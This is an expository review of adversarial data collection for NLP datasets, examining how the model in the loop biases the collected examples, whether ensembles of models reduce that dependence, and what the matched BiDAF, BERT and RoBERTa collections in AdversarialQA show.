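# How the model in the loop shapes adversarially collected training data, and whether ensembles of models reduce the effect

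## How a model in the loop decides which examples are kept

Adversarial data collection is a way of building machine learning datasets in which people write examples that a particular model gets wrong. Researchers use these examples to train models, test them, or both. The practice spread through language research around 2019 and 2020 because models were overtaking human scores on standard tests soon after the tests appeared, but still failing on simple sentences. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) reports that models passed the human score on GLUE, a well-known collection of tests, in about a year. Models could score well partly because the tests contained shortcuts. In a dataset of questions about pictures, the answer to "how many" was so often "2" that a model could do well without using the picture. People who can see a model's answers can find such shortcuts and write examples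 on which the model fails.

The model in the loop is the model whose errors determine which examples are kept during collection, and an annotator is a person who writes examples intended to fool it. A different model would have made different errors and might have produced a different dataset. Model dependence is how much the data would have differed if another model had been used.

### One sentence, from writing to retraining

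Much of this work concerns natural language inference (NLI), in which a model has to decide whether a passage supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected such sentences from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

Each annotator received a passage and a target label. One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, which the instructions phrased as "definitely incorrect", and the annotator wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model wrongly classified this sentence as supported by the passage. If the model had classified it correctly, the annotator would have tried another sentence for the same passage and label, until the model erred or the tries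 ran out (five in the first round of collection, ten in later rounds). After each submission, annotators immediately saw the probability the model gave to each label.

When the model's answer differs from the annotator's label, the annotator may be the one who is mistaken. Nie and colleagues therefore asked two other people to label each such sentence, and a third if those two disagreed. One of the people who checked the melee sentence thought that the passage did not show whether it was true, but the third sided with the annotator. The sentence then counted as a fooling example, meaning one that the model gets wrong and whose label other people confirm. Annotators earned a bonus for fooling examples.

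The researchers next split the data into training, development and test sets. The development and test sets contained only fooling examples, 1,000 each in the first round, and the test set included work by annotators who contributed nothing to the training data. The training set contained both fooling examples and sentences that the model had classified correctly, which nobody had checked. The researchers then trained a new model on the enlarged data and began again. A round is one such cycle of collecting examples against a model and then usually retraining or replacing it.

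In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had annotators write questions about a passage and highlight the answer in it. They counted the model's answer as right if its word overlap with the annotator's, measured by F1 score, was above 40 percent, and kept only the questions the model got wrong. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) kept sentences with confirmed labels whether or not they had fooled the model. More recently, language models have also written the examples. The system in *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) gives a language model a passage and a desired label and asks it for a single sentence.

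### Selection and steering

The model in the loop shapes the data through selection and steering. Selection happens after an example is written, when the annotator is rewarded for it, or it is kept in the dataset, only if the model gets it wrong. Steering happens during writing, as annotators who see the model's answers learn how it tends to answer and write more examples of the kinds it handles badly.

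A model can select examples without influencing how they are written. In adversarial filtering, researchers take an existing pool of examples and remove the ones that are easy for a chosen model. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish this from live annotation, where annotators can probe the model for weaknesses and target them. They also observe that an ordinary dataset is a limiting case of live annotation, in which the model is always wrong and every question passes. When the model gets nearly everything right, few questions pass, and which ones do depends heavily on the errors it still makes.

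Steering is harder to see in a finished dataset, but researchers have designed data collection to encourage it. Wallace and colleagues asked annotators for ten sentences per passage to help them understand the model better, and found that this produced harder examples.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the two routes side by side. The researchers randomly assigned annotators to write questions against BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018), against ELECTRA (a later one), or with no model present. Everyone wrote five questions per passage, and annotators who fooled the model with all five received double pay for the task. The researchers then built three sets, each containing as many questions per passage as had fooled the model: the fooling questions themselves, a random sample of all the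 questions written against the model, and a random sample of those written with no model.

Only steering, the change in how people write when they are trying to beat a model, can make the two random draws differ. Any further difference in the fooling set comes from selection. Among the 1,130 development questions in each BERT set, 148 began with "when" in the set written with no model, 103 in the random draw from annotators facing BERT, and 50 in the set that fooled it. Steering therefore accounts for a drop of 45 and selection for another 53. Questions about dates also fell against ELECTRA, from 223 to 157 to 86. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the models were good at dates and that annotators noticed this and stopped asking about them. This is a natural explanation, but it is an inference from the counts.

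A dataset still depends on the model in the loop even if it keeps the examples the model classified correctly. In the first round of Adversarial NLI, BERT classified about 70 percent of the sentences correctly, and those sentences went into the training set. Selection hardly affected them, but the people who wrote them were all trying to fool BERT.

### Why test sets and training sets suffer differently

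If a test set consists only of one model's errors, that model scores zero on it, as the BERT model did in the first round of Adversarial NLI. Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that one can build such a set against any model that makes errors, so a score of zero is no evidence of the model's ability. Models similar enough to the one in the loop will also score badly, however capable they are.

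Keeping examples according to one model's errors also makes comparisons between models less reliable. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that a new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the model in the loop or merely by making different ones, because the test lacks the examples that would expose those different errors. A developer could even avoid the older model's training text so that the new model makes different errors. A skill that the model in the loop has mastered may also drop out of the test, which would then not show that a later model lacks it.

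Designers of newer tests still check for this kind of effect, although the bias may not run in the same direction. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used models from five families to filter its questions. Because this could give those families an advantage, the paper compares them with three general-purpose models that were not used in the filtering.

Some dependence on the model in the loop is useful in training data. If the aim is to repair that model, its own errors are the right material. Problems arise when somebody uses the data to train a model that was not in the loop, including one built later. Examples aimed at the old model's quirks may do little to improve the new one, and the kinds of question that annotators gave up on will be scarce. Wallace and colleagues compare this to a known problem in active learning, where a model selects the examples for people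 to label and the resulting data can suit that model too closely.

Mixing in standard data, which annotators produce for the same task with no model in the loop, is also an easy partial remedy for training data. It helps a test set less, because the examples people wrote against one model still put that model and related models at a disadvantage. A dataset can therefore be unfair as a test but good for training, and evidence about one use does not establish whether the dataset suits the other.

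### What an ensemble can vary, and when it counts as fooled

The obvious response is to put several models in the loop. How much this changes depends on how the models differ. They can differ in architecture, which is the design of the network, or in their training. Training a network on a large body of text produces a base model, such as BERT. Researchers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on examples of the task. Fine-tuning is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes these random parts. Two versions of a model that differ only in seed have the same architecture, earlier training and task data.

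Bowman notes that RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two later base models, have nearly the same architecture as BERT. They can still behave very differently. On one small test of commonsense reasoning, BERT scores slightly below chance, while DeBERTa reaches 96 percent. Sharing a base model does seem to matter a good deal. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that filtered test sets were especially hard for models built on the same base model as the one that did the filtering.

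An ensemble in the loop also needs a rule for when an example has fooled it. Under the random-draw rule, a randomly chosen member judges each attempt. Nie and colleagues used this rule in their second and third rounds, with RoBERTa models that differed in random seed, so that annotators would not exploit the weaknesses of a single model. The any-member rule keeps an example if at least one member gets it wrong. Bowman and Dahl describe adversarial filtering this way, as selecting examples on which "one or more" models fail. The all-members rule keeps an example only if every member gets it wrong. *ExAct* (2025), a test about videos of skilled actions, comes close to this rule. Its filter shows a panel of language models the five answer options without the video and drops the question if more than 20 percent of the models pick the right one.

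Suppose an ensemble has three members and a sentence fools two of them. The any-member rule keeps it, the all-members rule rejects it, and the random-draw rule keeps it with probability two thirds.

The choice of rule also affects what annotators learn. If a single member's error is enough, an annotator can find the weakest member and write only against it, so the ensemble works much like a single model. If every member has to fail, annotators can succeed only by exploiting a weakness that all the members share. If the member is drawn at random, a trick that works on one member succeeds only when that member is drawn, and feedback from one attempt may mislead the annotator about the next. How much these differences change the data depends on how much the members' errors overlap.

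### The Dynabench proposal

Dynabench is a web platform for adversarial data collection that Facebook's AI researchers launched in September 2020. In *Dynabench*, the paper describing the platform, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) respond to the objection that the data may depend too heavily on the model in the loop. They accept that this is a risk and propose that, when it becomes a problem, ensembles of many different architectures can be put in the loop, for example the best current ones, with multiple seeds. They doubt that it is a big problem yet, because results on Adversarial NLI do not differ dramatically from model to model.

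Kiela and colleagues call it a "very valid" objection that models that do not exist yet cannot be put in the loop. They answer that an ensemble of architectures is a reasonable approximation to future models "if and only if the models are not too bad at their task". They seem to reason that good models, especially in aggregate, probably have decision boundaries (the divisions between inputs that get different labels) close to the correct one. Their remaining errors would then lie near that boundary, among examples that are hard for the task itself. A poor model would also err on easy examples, and those errors would reflect the model more than the task.

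The claim that an ensemble can stand in for models nobody has built is much stronger than the claim that it makes the data less dependent on any single member. Several capable models that learned from much the same text could share a weakness that their successors lack, and being good at the task doesn't rule this out. It is therefore easier to accept that the members must be good at the task than that this is enough for the ensemble to stand in for future models.

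Kiela and colleagues do not present either claim as a finding. They say there are "no guarantees" that current models are good enough, and they do not specify which rule an ensemble should follow. A fourth round of NLI collection, against two architectures at once, had only started when they wrote. They list the effects of ensembles in the loop among the questions researchers could investigate with Dynabench.

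## What selection against one model or several does in theory

When the candidates already exist and the models only select among them, simple arithmetic shows much of how the selection rule and the overlap in the models' errors change a dataset. This leaves out steering for now.

### Two equally good models and an absent one

The numbers in this example are invented. Annotators have written 1,000 candidate examples with correct labels. Models A and B each get 200 of them wrong, so both are 80 percent accurate. Of the 1,000 candidates, 80 fool both models, 120 fool only A, 120 fool only B and 680 fool neither.

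With A alone in the loop, the dataset consists of A's 200 errors, so A scores zero on it. B answers 120 correctly and scores 60 percent. The models are equally good, and putting B in the loop instead would have reversed their ranking.

Now add model C, an absent model, meaning one that was not in the loop. C misses half of the 80 shared errors and 30 percent of the examples that fool only one of A and B. On A's errors it misses 40 + 36 = 76 and scores 62 percent. The same calculation for each rule gives:

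| Rule | Examples kept | A's score | B's score | C's score | Candidates needed to keep 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 200 | 0% | 60% | 62% | 5,000 |
| Random draw | about 200 | 30% | 30% | 62% | 5,000 |
| Any member | 320 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 65% | 3,125 |
| All members | 80 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 12,500 |

The random-draw rule divides the disadvantage between A and B and does not change the difficulty for C. When the members are equally accurate, a random-draw dataset is a half-and-half mixture of the datasets that A and B would have produced alone, so an absent model's score is the average of its scores on those two.

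That average can still be useful because it makes a model's score depend less on which model the examples were collected against. Suppose C shares a base model with B, and misses 50 percent of the examples that fool only B but 10 percent of those that fool only A. C would score 74 percent on A's errors, 50 percent on B's, and 62 percent under random draw. But if the ensemble's members differ in accuracy, the weaker one supplies more of the data. If B had missed only 100 candidates, two thirds of the random-draw set would have come from A's errors.

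The all-members rule selects examples that both A and B miss, and it collects far fewer of them. These examples are harder for C only because C misses 50 percent of them, compared with 30 percent of the examples that only one of A and B misses. This difference is plausible when an example is hard in itself. But if A and B share a shortcut that C lacks, C might miss only 30 percent of the examples they both miss, and would then score 70 percent under every rule. Kiela and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can approximate future models, which in effect assumes that future models will resemble C as first described.

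Even then, the test omits some of C's errors. If C is exactly as accurate as A and B, it must also be wrong on 88 of the 680 candidates that fooled neither A nor B, and no rule keeps any of those candidates.

The random-draw figures assume that a model judges each candidate once. If an annotator can resubmit nearly the same sentence until the draw falls on a model it fools, random draw behaves more like the any-member rule. The example also assumes that every label is right, and checking labels matters more as the rule gets stricter. If ten of the 80 shared errors were really wrong labels, they would make up 1 percent of the pool, 5 percent of the set kept with A alone, and 12.5 percent of the all-members set.

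### Retrained copies of one model

An ensemble can also consist of copies that differ only in seed. Let p be the chance that such a copy answers a given item correctly. With one copy in the loop, the item enters the dataset with probability 1 − p. A fresh copy then answers it correctly with probability p. Over a large pool, the fresh copy's expected accuracy on the kept items is

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p),

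where both sums run over all the items in the pool.

A second invented pool has 700 items that every copy gets right (p = 1), 200 that half of the copies get right (p = 0.5) and 100 that every copy misses (p = 0). Each copy is 80 percent accurate overall. The copy in the loop misses about 100 of the items with p = 0.5 and all 100 with p = 0. A fresh copy that was never in the loop gets about 50 of those 200 missed items right, so it scores 25 percent on them, 55 points below its accuracy on the full pool.

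Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they had separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that independently written programs fail independently only if the share of programs that would fail on an input is the same for practically every input. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) called this share the input's difficulty and showed that the chance of two programs both failing is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty.

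For a retrained copy, an item's difficulty is 1 − p. In the invented pool, difficulty has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.11, so two copies both miss 150 items in 1,000, compared with 40 if their errors were independent. Each copy therefore misses 75 percent of the items the other misses, which matches the fresh copy's score of 25 percent on the selected items. If p were 0.8 for every item, the copies' errors would be independent and a fresh copy would still score 80 percent on those items.

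Experiments with real programs support the theory. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applied the same test to 48 versions written by AI coding agents. At least two versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

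Adding seeds to the loop therefore has limited benefit. If a new copy judges each attempt, an item still enters the dataset with probability 1 − p, and a fresh copy still scores 25 percent. The only gain is that no single copy scores zero. Requiring five copies to fail together lowers a fresh copy's score to about 3 percent, because the dataset keeps all 100 items that every copy misses but only about 6 of the 200 middling ones. This works well for isolating the fixed weaknesses of one kind of model, but the resulting test is unfair to that kind of model.

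The 25 percent follows from the invented values of p. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) suggests another reference point. It shows that two copies of a network, trained separately with stochastic gradient descent, disagree about as often as one copy errs if the copies are jointly calibrated. Joint calibration means that when 70 percent of copies choose an answer, it is right 70 percent of the time. On a task with two possible answers, copies disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. Calibration then implies that they share half of their errors, so a fresh copy would score 50 percent on the examples that the first copy gets wrong. With more than two answers it would score at most 50 percent, because two wrong copies can also disagree with each other.

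The invented pool falls below this mark because every copy is wrong about its last 100 items, which violates calibration. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can worsen as disagreement grows, so the 50 percent figure is also unreliable for difficult data.

Theory gives a better reason to mix architectures. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extended the earlier model to versions that teams build by different methods, and showed that different methods lower the chance of joint failure. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, explain that this applies to neural networks because each method has its own difficulty function, so an input that is hard for one may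 be easy for another. Two models could then fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. In their experiments with image classifiers, mixing architectures made the predictions more diverse.

### Why overlapping errors limit an ensemble

The correlation between two models' errors puts both invented pools on one scale. It is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they make exactly the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate of shared errors in terms of the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the correlation ρ:

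shared errors = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁)) √(e₂(1 − e₂)).

They apply this formula to models that judge false claims, but it holds for any two sets of right and wrong answers. For A and B it becomes 0.08 = 0.04 + 0.16ρ, so their correlation ρ is 0.25, compared with 0.69 for the retrained copies. When two models are equally accurate, each one's accuracy on the other's errors is its ordinary accuracy times (1 − ρ). B therefore scores 80 × 0.75 = 60 percent on A's errors, and a fresh copy scores 25 percent on its predecessor's.

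By the same result, adding members to an ensemble narrows the gap between models inside and outside the loop, but the data stay concentrated where models of this kind fail. Suppose a random-draw ensemble has k members, all as accurate as A and B, with errors correlated at 0.25. Each member scores zero on the share of the data that comes from its own errors and 60 percent on the rest. Its overall score is therefore 30 percent with two members, 48 percent with five and 54 percent with ten. A model of the same kind outside the ensemble scores 60 percent whatever the ensemble's size. An equally accurate later model whose errors were independent of the members' errors would score 80 percent.

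Gorbett and colleagues measured how correlated errors are across 15 real models from five families, using probes, which are simple classifiers that label a claim based on a model's internal activity. The error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. On the invented pool, that difference would cut the shared errors from 98 to 82 and raise each model's score on the other's errors from 51 to 59 percent. In the study's own data, pairing across families had almost no benefit. Shared errors fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one type of probe and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another, because the effect of family was small compared with the variation between pairs.

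Other measurements also find that family matters less than the proposal requires. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them on a mixture of mostly easy tests, and 0.40 within and 0.38 across on a harder one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate unknown quantities and found that pairs from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. The errors of any two models on the same item correlated strongly, at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme items.

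Better models may not help as much as Kiela and colleagues hope, either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The study measured how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong together, but it is still evidence against the idea that capable models from different companies will have unrelated weaknesses.

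With three or more members, pairwise correlations no longer determine how many candidates the all-members rule will keep. Suppose a third model also misses 200 of the 1,000 candidates and shares 80 errors with A and 80 with B. All three could then share anywhere from 0 to 80 errors. Chen proves the general point and also compares 67 models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. All 67 missed the same 5.2 percent of problems, while a statistical model that matched every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 percent. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that even the members of a very large and varied panel can all miss the same problems.

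Designers can choose ensemble members by how differently they behave instead of by name. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the outputs of 38 models to estimate how similarly they produce text. Ensembles chosen to be dissimilar in this way agreed on a wrong answer less often than equally capable ensembles did. For adversarial collection, the most direct check would be to run the proposed members on a common pool of standard data and count their shared errors before anyone starts writing examples.

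### What a fixed pool leaves out

This arithmetic leaves out steering, which changes the pool of candidates. The next thousand candidates people write against A would differ from the thousand they would have written against B.

Suppose annotators learn from A's answers and raise its errors from 200 to 300 per thousand. If B answers all 100 of the extra examples correctly, its score on the kept data rises from 60 to 73 percent, and the gap between the models widens. If B also gets all 100 wrong, its score falls to 40 percent. Steering can therefore increase or reduce model dependence, and only experiments with annotators can show which happens.

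### Progress over many rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether models keep improving as rounds accumulate. They also leave out steering, by assuming idealised annotators who return a random sample of the current model's errors on all the examples of interest. Each round consists of training a classifier, collecting its errors, and mixing these in equal parts with the standard data and the errors from earlier rounds to form the next training set. The classifier may err on a small fraction ε of its training data. The goal is an error rate well below ε over all the examples of interest, since the cases that a 95 percent accurate model misses may be the important ones.

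If training were perfect (ε = 0), no classifier would repeat an earlier one's error, and a majority vote of three would always be right. With imperfect training, half of the second classifier's training set consists of the first one's errors. The second classifier errs on at most ε of the whole set, so it errs on at most 2ε of those errors. Since the first classifier errs on at most ε of all examples, the two fail together on at most 2ε². The same reasoning gives 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs. The vote fails only where at least two classifiers fail, so its error is at most the sum of these, 11ε², or 0.11 percent when ε is 1 percent. The bound assumes that the standard data resemble the full range of examples, and it loosens as they diverge.

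The guarantee applies to the classifiers' combined vote, so it does not cover someone who deploys only the latest model. The third classifier alone may err on as much as 3ε of the standard data, because those data make up only a third of its training set. Adversarial rounds help here by making the classifiers err on different examples, which makes their vote more accurate.

Progress can stall after three rounds. For any number of further rounds and any weighting of the data or the votes, Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which the vote's error never falls below ε²/8. Each classifier in this case makes many new errors and a few that all the classifiers share. Annotators report the shared errors each time, but these are such a small part of the total that the next classifier can miss all of them and keep its error within ε. The majority vote then fails on exactly those examples. Overlapping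 errors limit the vote here too, even though the classifiers come from successive rounds.

This is a worst case, so the researchers simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and SNLI, a standard set of NLI sentences. They used small networks and no human annotators. They kept only examples that a first classifier had answered correctly, so that zero error was attainable, but the vote's error never reached zero in either simulation. For each sequence of rounds, they also calculated how often the vote repeated an error that two of its classifiers shared. The early values of this overlap correlated with the vote's final error at 0.46 in one simulation and 0.68 in the other, while the vote's own early error barely predicted it.

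Wrong labels make the problem worse. If more than a fraction ε of the examples have random labels, no classifier can learn those labels, and the mislabeled examples soon make up a substantial part of the training data. The classifiers can then do unexpectedly badly on ordinary examples.

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a design that puts a combined classifier in the loop. It starts with three rounds, takes the majority vote of the resulting classifiers, and asks annotators for examples that the vote gets wrong. These errors go into the data for a second set of three rounds, and the errors of both sets' votes go into the data for a third. A final majority vote over the three votes reduces the error to the order of ε³, and in the worst case the error is of that order, so the design cannot guarantee better. An example counts as an error of a vote when at least two of the three classifiers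 miss it, which is stricter than requiring any one to miss it and looser than requiring all three to.

The gain requires nine rounds of training, which must run one after another. The researchers note that running the collections in parallel would bring no guaranteed benefit, because annotators might find the same weaknesses in each. The theorem therefore lends little support to using an ensemble of ready-made architectures, because nobody has trained them to make different errors.

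Later theory addresses parts of the problem. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) analyses the selection of easy or hard training examples by a model other than the learner. An example counts as hard if it is close to the selecting model's decision boundary, so it can be hard for the selector and easy for the learner. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) considers automated evaluators that improve against a changing pool of adversarial examples. It guarantees that an evaluator's score falls from one stage to the next by no more than the shift in scoring caused by the change of pool, plus an allowance for estimation error. Fixed examples carry three quarters of the weight in that score, which limits how far a new pool can move it.

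## Matched collections against three models of different strength

How much a dataset changes with the model in the loop has to be measured. Bartolo and colleagues did this in *Beat the AI* by running one collection protocol three times, each with a different model in the loop, and then training and testing all three models on all three datasets. The project cost about $27,000. Phang and colleagues point out that expense is one reason so few datasets of this kind exist.

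The standard data came from SQuAD, which has about 88,000 training questions on Wikipedia passages. Every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. All three models in the loop were trained on SQuAD. The weakest was BiDAF, introduced in *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016). Like other networks before BERT, it processed text in sequence and did not start from a large pretrained language model. The other two were the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. On SQuAD's validation questions, BiDAF scored 77.5 F1, BERT 90.3 and RoBERTa 93.6.

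### Beating the model

Annotators revised or replaced each question until the F1 score between the model's answer and the one they had highlighted was 40 percent or lower. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the annotator's answer and the share of the annotator's words that appear in the model's.

Bartolo and colleagues chose this low threshold so that small differences in where an answer begins or ends would not count as errors. If the annotator highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", F1 is 80 percent and the model wins. An answer that contains the correct text can still count as an error if it is too long. If the annotator highlights one word and the model gives five words that include it, F1 is 33 percent and the annotator wins. On the questions that fooled it, each model therefore has an exact match score (the share of answers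 identical to the reference) of zero but an F1 score of about 5 or 6.

Annotators earned $2 for a task of up to five successful questions. They fooled BiDAF 59.4 percent of the time, BERT 47.1 percent and RoBERTa 44.0 percent. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally easy to fool, and annotators even spent slightly less time per task against RoBERTa (686 seconds on average) than against BERT (722 seconds).

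Each collection produced 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions. The researchers released the three sets together as AdversarialQA. The project's website, *Three New RC Datasets*, describes the questions as challenging for current models, "at least the ones used as adversaries in the annotation loop".

To remove bad questions, the researchers gave every development and test question to at least three other people and kept it only if at least one of them found the annotator's answer. In the BiDAF set, 87.95 percent of questions passed, compared with 85.41 percent in the BERT set and 82.63 percent in the RoBERTa set. Even the questions that passed were harder for people when the model in the loop was stronger. A randomly chosen checker scored 78.5 F1 on the test questions collected with BiDAF, 76.9 on those collected with BERT and 73.7 on those collected with RoBERTa.

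Nobody checked the training questions in this way, although the researchers threw out all the work of annotators who did badly in the checks. If the training questions resembled the checked ones, between 12 and 17 percent of them had answers that three people could not reproduce. Some of those questions will have been valid but hard. The rest are label errors, probably most common in the set collected against the strongest model, which complicates the training comparisons below.

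### Retraining the model in the loop

Every question in a set had fooled the same trained model. To see how much this depended on the training run, Bartolo and colleagues trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the seed. On the development sets, the retrained models averaged an exact match of 10.7 percent for BiDAF, 19.7 percent for BERT and 15.7 percent for RoBERTa, compared with 0 for the original models. Results on the test sets were similar.

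A fresh copy of BERT could therefore answer about one in five of the questions that had beaten the original. Some recovery is expected, since the retraining formula gives zero only if every copy makes the same errors. The copies would have won more often under the rule used during collection, because an answer can pass its 40 percent threshold without matching exactly.

Bartolo and colleagues took this as a reason to use ensembles in future collections and "reduce the dependency on one particular model instantiation". The reasoning is sound for an ensemble of copies trained with different random seeds, at least if a question is kept only when every copy fails. However, the experiment didn't test such an ensemble, and a typical newly trained copy still failed on most of the questions.

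The paper cited for the suggestion, *Strength in Numbers* (2018), is about defending image classifiers against attack. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers with the same architecture and different starting weights. An algorithm made tiny changes to images to fool the pair's averaged prediction, and the pair learned from the altered images as a single model. This made the pair harder to attack than one larger network with about as many parameters as the pair, and harder than two networks trained separately. The paper does not show whether people who write against an ensemble produce more general data.

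The seed experiment also could not show whether mixing architectures helps, since each copy had the same architecture as the original. Bartolo and colleagues also tested models on each of the three sets after training them only on SQuAD, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives exact-match scores on the test questions. When a model is tested on the set collected with it, the score is the average for newly trained copies.

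| Model trained on SQuAD | BiDAF-collected | BERT-collected | RoBERTa-collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 11.6 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| BERT | 46.4 | 24.4 | 17.3 |
| RoBERTa | 48.9 | 31.3 | 16.1 |

BERT scored 24.4 here but 18.9 on the same test in the seed experiment, which was a separate batch of runs. The gap is too large for seed variation alone, so some training setting probably differed.

On the RoBERTa-collected questions, BERT did barely better than a freshly trained RoBERTa. If questions had been kept only when a second model also failed, BERT would have removed about as many of them as another RoBERTa. BiDAF, the model least like RoBERTa, would have removed only half as many, because it gets most of them wrong too. When every member of an ensemble must fail, a weak model adds little, however much its design differs from the others'.

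Comparing BERT with RoBERTa is also a poor test of architecture, because the two models have nearly the same one. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) mainly changed BERT's training. They used ten times as much text and much larger batches, and dropped the task of judging whether two passages belong together. BiDAF is the only one of the three models with a clearly different architecture, and it is also by far the weakest.

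### Learning from another model's errors

The main experiment asked whether questions collected against one model can teach another. Bartolo and colleagues trained each model on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. The 10,000 standard questions came from the same passages as the others, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of passages can explain the differences. RoBERTa's F1 scores, averaged over ten seeds, were:

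| RoBERTa trained on 10,000 questions | Standard test | BiDAF-collected test | BERT-collected test | RoBERTa-collected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF-collected | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT-collected | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa-collected | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa raised RoBERTa's score on new questions of that kind from 22.1 to 41.0. Training on questions that had fooled BiDAF raised it to 39.9, which is 94 percent of the same gain. The 1.1-point difference is no larger than the usual variation between seeds. BERT scored slightly lower on new questions that had fooled BERT after training on questions of the same kind (47.9) than after training on questions that had fooled BiDAF (48.8).

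This is the study's best evidence for Bartolo and colleagues' conclusion that later models can still learn from questions collected against a weaker one. The BiDAF-collected set was still in use in 2021, when *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* listed it among its training datasets, but this does not show how much the set helped.

The model in the loop still affected the data. Training on the BiDAF-collected questions scored 7.2 points higher than training on the RoBERTa-collected questions on the BiDAF-collected test, but 1.1 points lower on the RoBERTa-collected test, so the BiDAF-collected questions were not simply better training material. With BERT as the learner, their advantage shrank from 9.1 points on the first test to 1.3 on the second. Training data works better when the test comes from the same collection, but for these two learners the general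 benefit of adversarial questions was larger than the benefit of this match.

BiDAF learned almost nothing from any of the three sets. After training on questions it had answered incorrectly, it scored 11.6 F1 on new questions of the same kind, compared with 15.7 after training on standard questions, and its score on the standard test fell from 54.3 to 20.9. The benefit therefore depends on the model being trained as well as the model in the loop, and a set that seems useless for one model may work well for a stronger one.

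As the model in the loop got stronger, RoBERTa's score on standard questions fell from 82.8 to 80.0, then 75.1, then 72.1. BERT's scores fell by almost the same amounts. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that questions written against a stronger model are less like the standard ones, or that BERT and RoBERTa struggle to learn from questions designed to beat them. Label errors may also contribute, since the share of questions that failed the human check also rose with the model's strength.

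The researchers found a similar decline on NaturalQuestions, a dataset whose questions came from people who had not seen the passage. RoBERTa scored 62.8 after training on standard questions and 66.9 after training on questions collected with BiDAF in the loop. With the two stronger models in the loop, the score fell to 63.6 and then 61.6. The weakest model in the loop therefore gave the best training data for this test, at least when the training set was small and contained only questions collected with that model.

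### Adding the full standard training set

In practice people seldom train on adversarial questions alone. Bartolo and colleagues repeated the experiment with all of SQuAD's training questions added to each set. RoBERTa's F1 scores then became:

| RoBERTa trained on | Standard test | BiDAF-collected test | BERT-collected test | RoBERTa-collected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
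| SQuAD + BiDAF-collected | 86.7 | 69.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 |
| SQuAD + BERT-collected | 86.7 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 43.7 |
| SQuAD + RoBERTa-collected | 86.5 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD + all three | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

Adding standard data, which outnumbered the adversarial questions by almost nine to one, eliminated the decline on standard questions. The spread between the three adversarial sets fell from 7.9 points to 0.2 on that test, and from 7.2 points to 0.9 on the BiDAF-collected test. Most of the apparent damage from a strong model in the loop thus came from leaving out ordinary questions.

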